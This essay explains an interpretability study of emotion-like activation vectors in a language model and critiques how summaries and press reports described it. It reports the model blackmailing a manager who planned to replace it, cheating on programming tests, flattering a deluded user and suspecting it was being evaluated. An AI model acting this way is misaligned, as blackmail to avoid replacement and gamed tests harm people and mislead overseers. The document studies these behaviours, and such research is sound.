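Steering showed that the vectors affect behaviour. In a blackmail test like the one described earlier, the model learns that the manager who plans to replace it is having an affair. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the activations' usual length, the model blackmailed the manager in 72 per cent of runs. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced this to zero. Adding "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail less common, so the increase under "desperate" was not simply a result of disturbing the model or making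 it more emotional.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. Sometimes the model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions". They did not study whether the model feels anything, and they stress that their results do not show that it does.

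Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for the public, keeps this caveat and most of the main experiments. It states that the model blackmailed the manager in 22 per cent of runs without steering, but that this model was an early version Anthropic never released and the released model rarely behaves this way.

The summary doesn't mention that, in the paper, steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. When steered towards "loving", it encouraged a user who believed that his paintings predicted the future. Steering away from these emotions made it harsher. The summary suggests that strengthening "calm" might reduce cheating on programming tasks, so a reader could think it makes the model safer in every respect. The summary also omits the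 researchers' warning that the vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories.

Press coverage left out more details. The key points of The Decoder's report include the 22 per cent figure and the effects of steering, but not that the model was an unreleased version. Someone who read only those points could think that a released model blackmails people in about a fifth of such situations. They also give the vector's name as "despair" instead of "desperate". The words suggest different behaviour, since a person in despair may give up while a desperate person may try anything.

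Genetic Literacy Project's *AI with human feelings?* (2026) reprints part of a WIRED article. The text stays close to the paper, describing "digital representations" of emotions and "so-called" functional emotions, but the full headline adds that Claude "edges closer" to human feelings, which the study did not measure. *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, from the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, is worded more carefully and puts "emotions" in quotation marks. But one of its captions links Claude's equivalents of emotion to solving complex problems adaptively, whereas in the programming experiments more desperation led to more cheating.

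### Familiar words and neutral ones

Some of these misunderstandings might not have arisen if the researchers had numbered their vectors instead of naming them. But Anthropic argues that avoiding psychological words has drawbacks too. "Desperate" refers to a pattern that researchers can measure, and the word helps people anticipate what the model will do. Someone who knew only that "vector 48" was active would have no reason to expect blackmail or cheating. Anthropic accepts that psychological words can also lead people to trust a model too much or become attached to it.

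A familiar word suggests many things at once, and researchers can check them separately. For "desperate", the paper's evidence is as follows:

| What the word suggests | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It grows under pressure | Yes, in a programming task it rose as attempts failed |
| It leads to drastic actions | Yes, steering increased blackmail and cheating |
| Other people can see it | Not always, as the model sometimes cheated in a composed tone |
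| It lasts for a while | Not found; the vector follows what matters for the next few words |
| It belongs to one individual | No, the same vector responds to users and fictional characters |
| Somebody feels it | Not tested |

The word is therefore a good guide to how the model may act under pressure, but not to whether it has a lasting mood. An engineer who wants an alarm for risky behaviour mainly needs the first two rows. A member of the public is likely to care most about the last row, where the word suggests an answer that the researchers do not have.

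The words "thoughts" and "beliefs" cause similar trouble in reports about NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in their abstract that Claude "believed" it was being evaluated, but later call the model's beliefs unobservable. The familiar word helps readers see why the finding matters, because they know that someone who suspects a test may behave differently. But it also makes the NLA's text, which can contain invented details, look like a transcript of the model's mind.

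A writer can keep a familiar word such as "desperate" and also say what the researchers measured. "Claude secretly thought it was being tested" could become "a tool that describes Claude's internal activity in words indicated that Claude suspected a test, though the tool sometimes produces false descriptions". "Claude became desperate and cheated" could become "Claude cheated more often when researchers strengthened a pattern linked to desperate characters in stories". These versions are longer and work less well as headlines, but readers need no technical knowledge to understand them.
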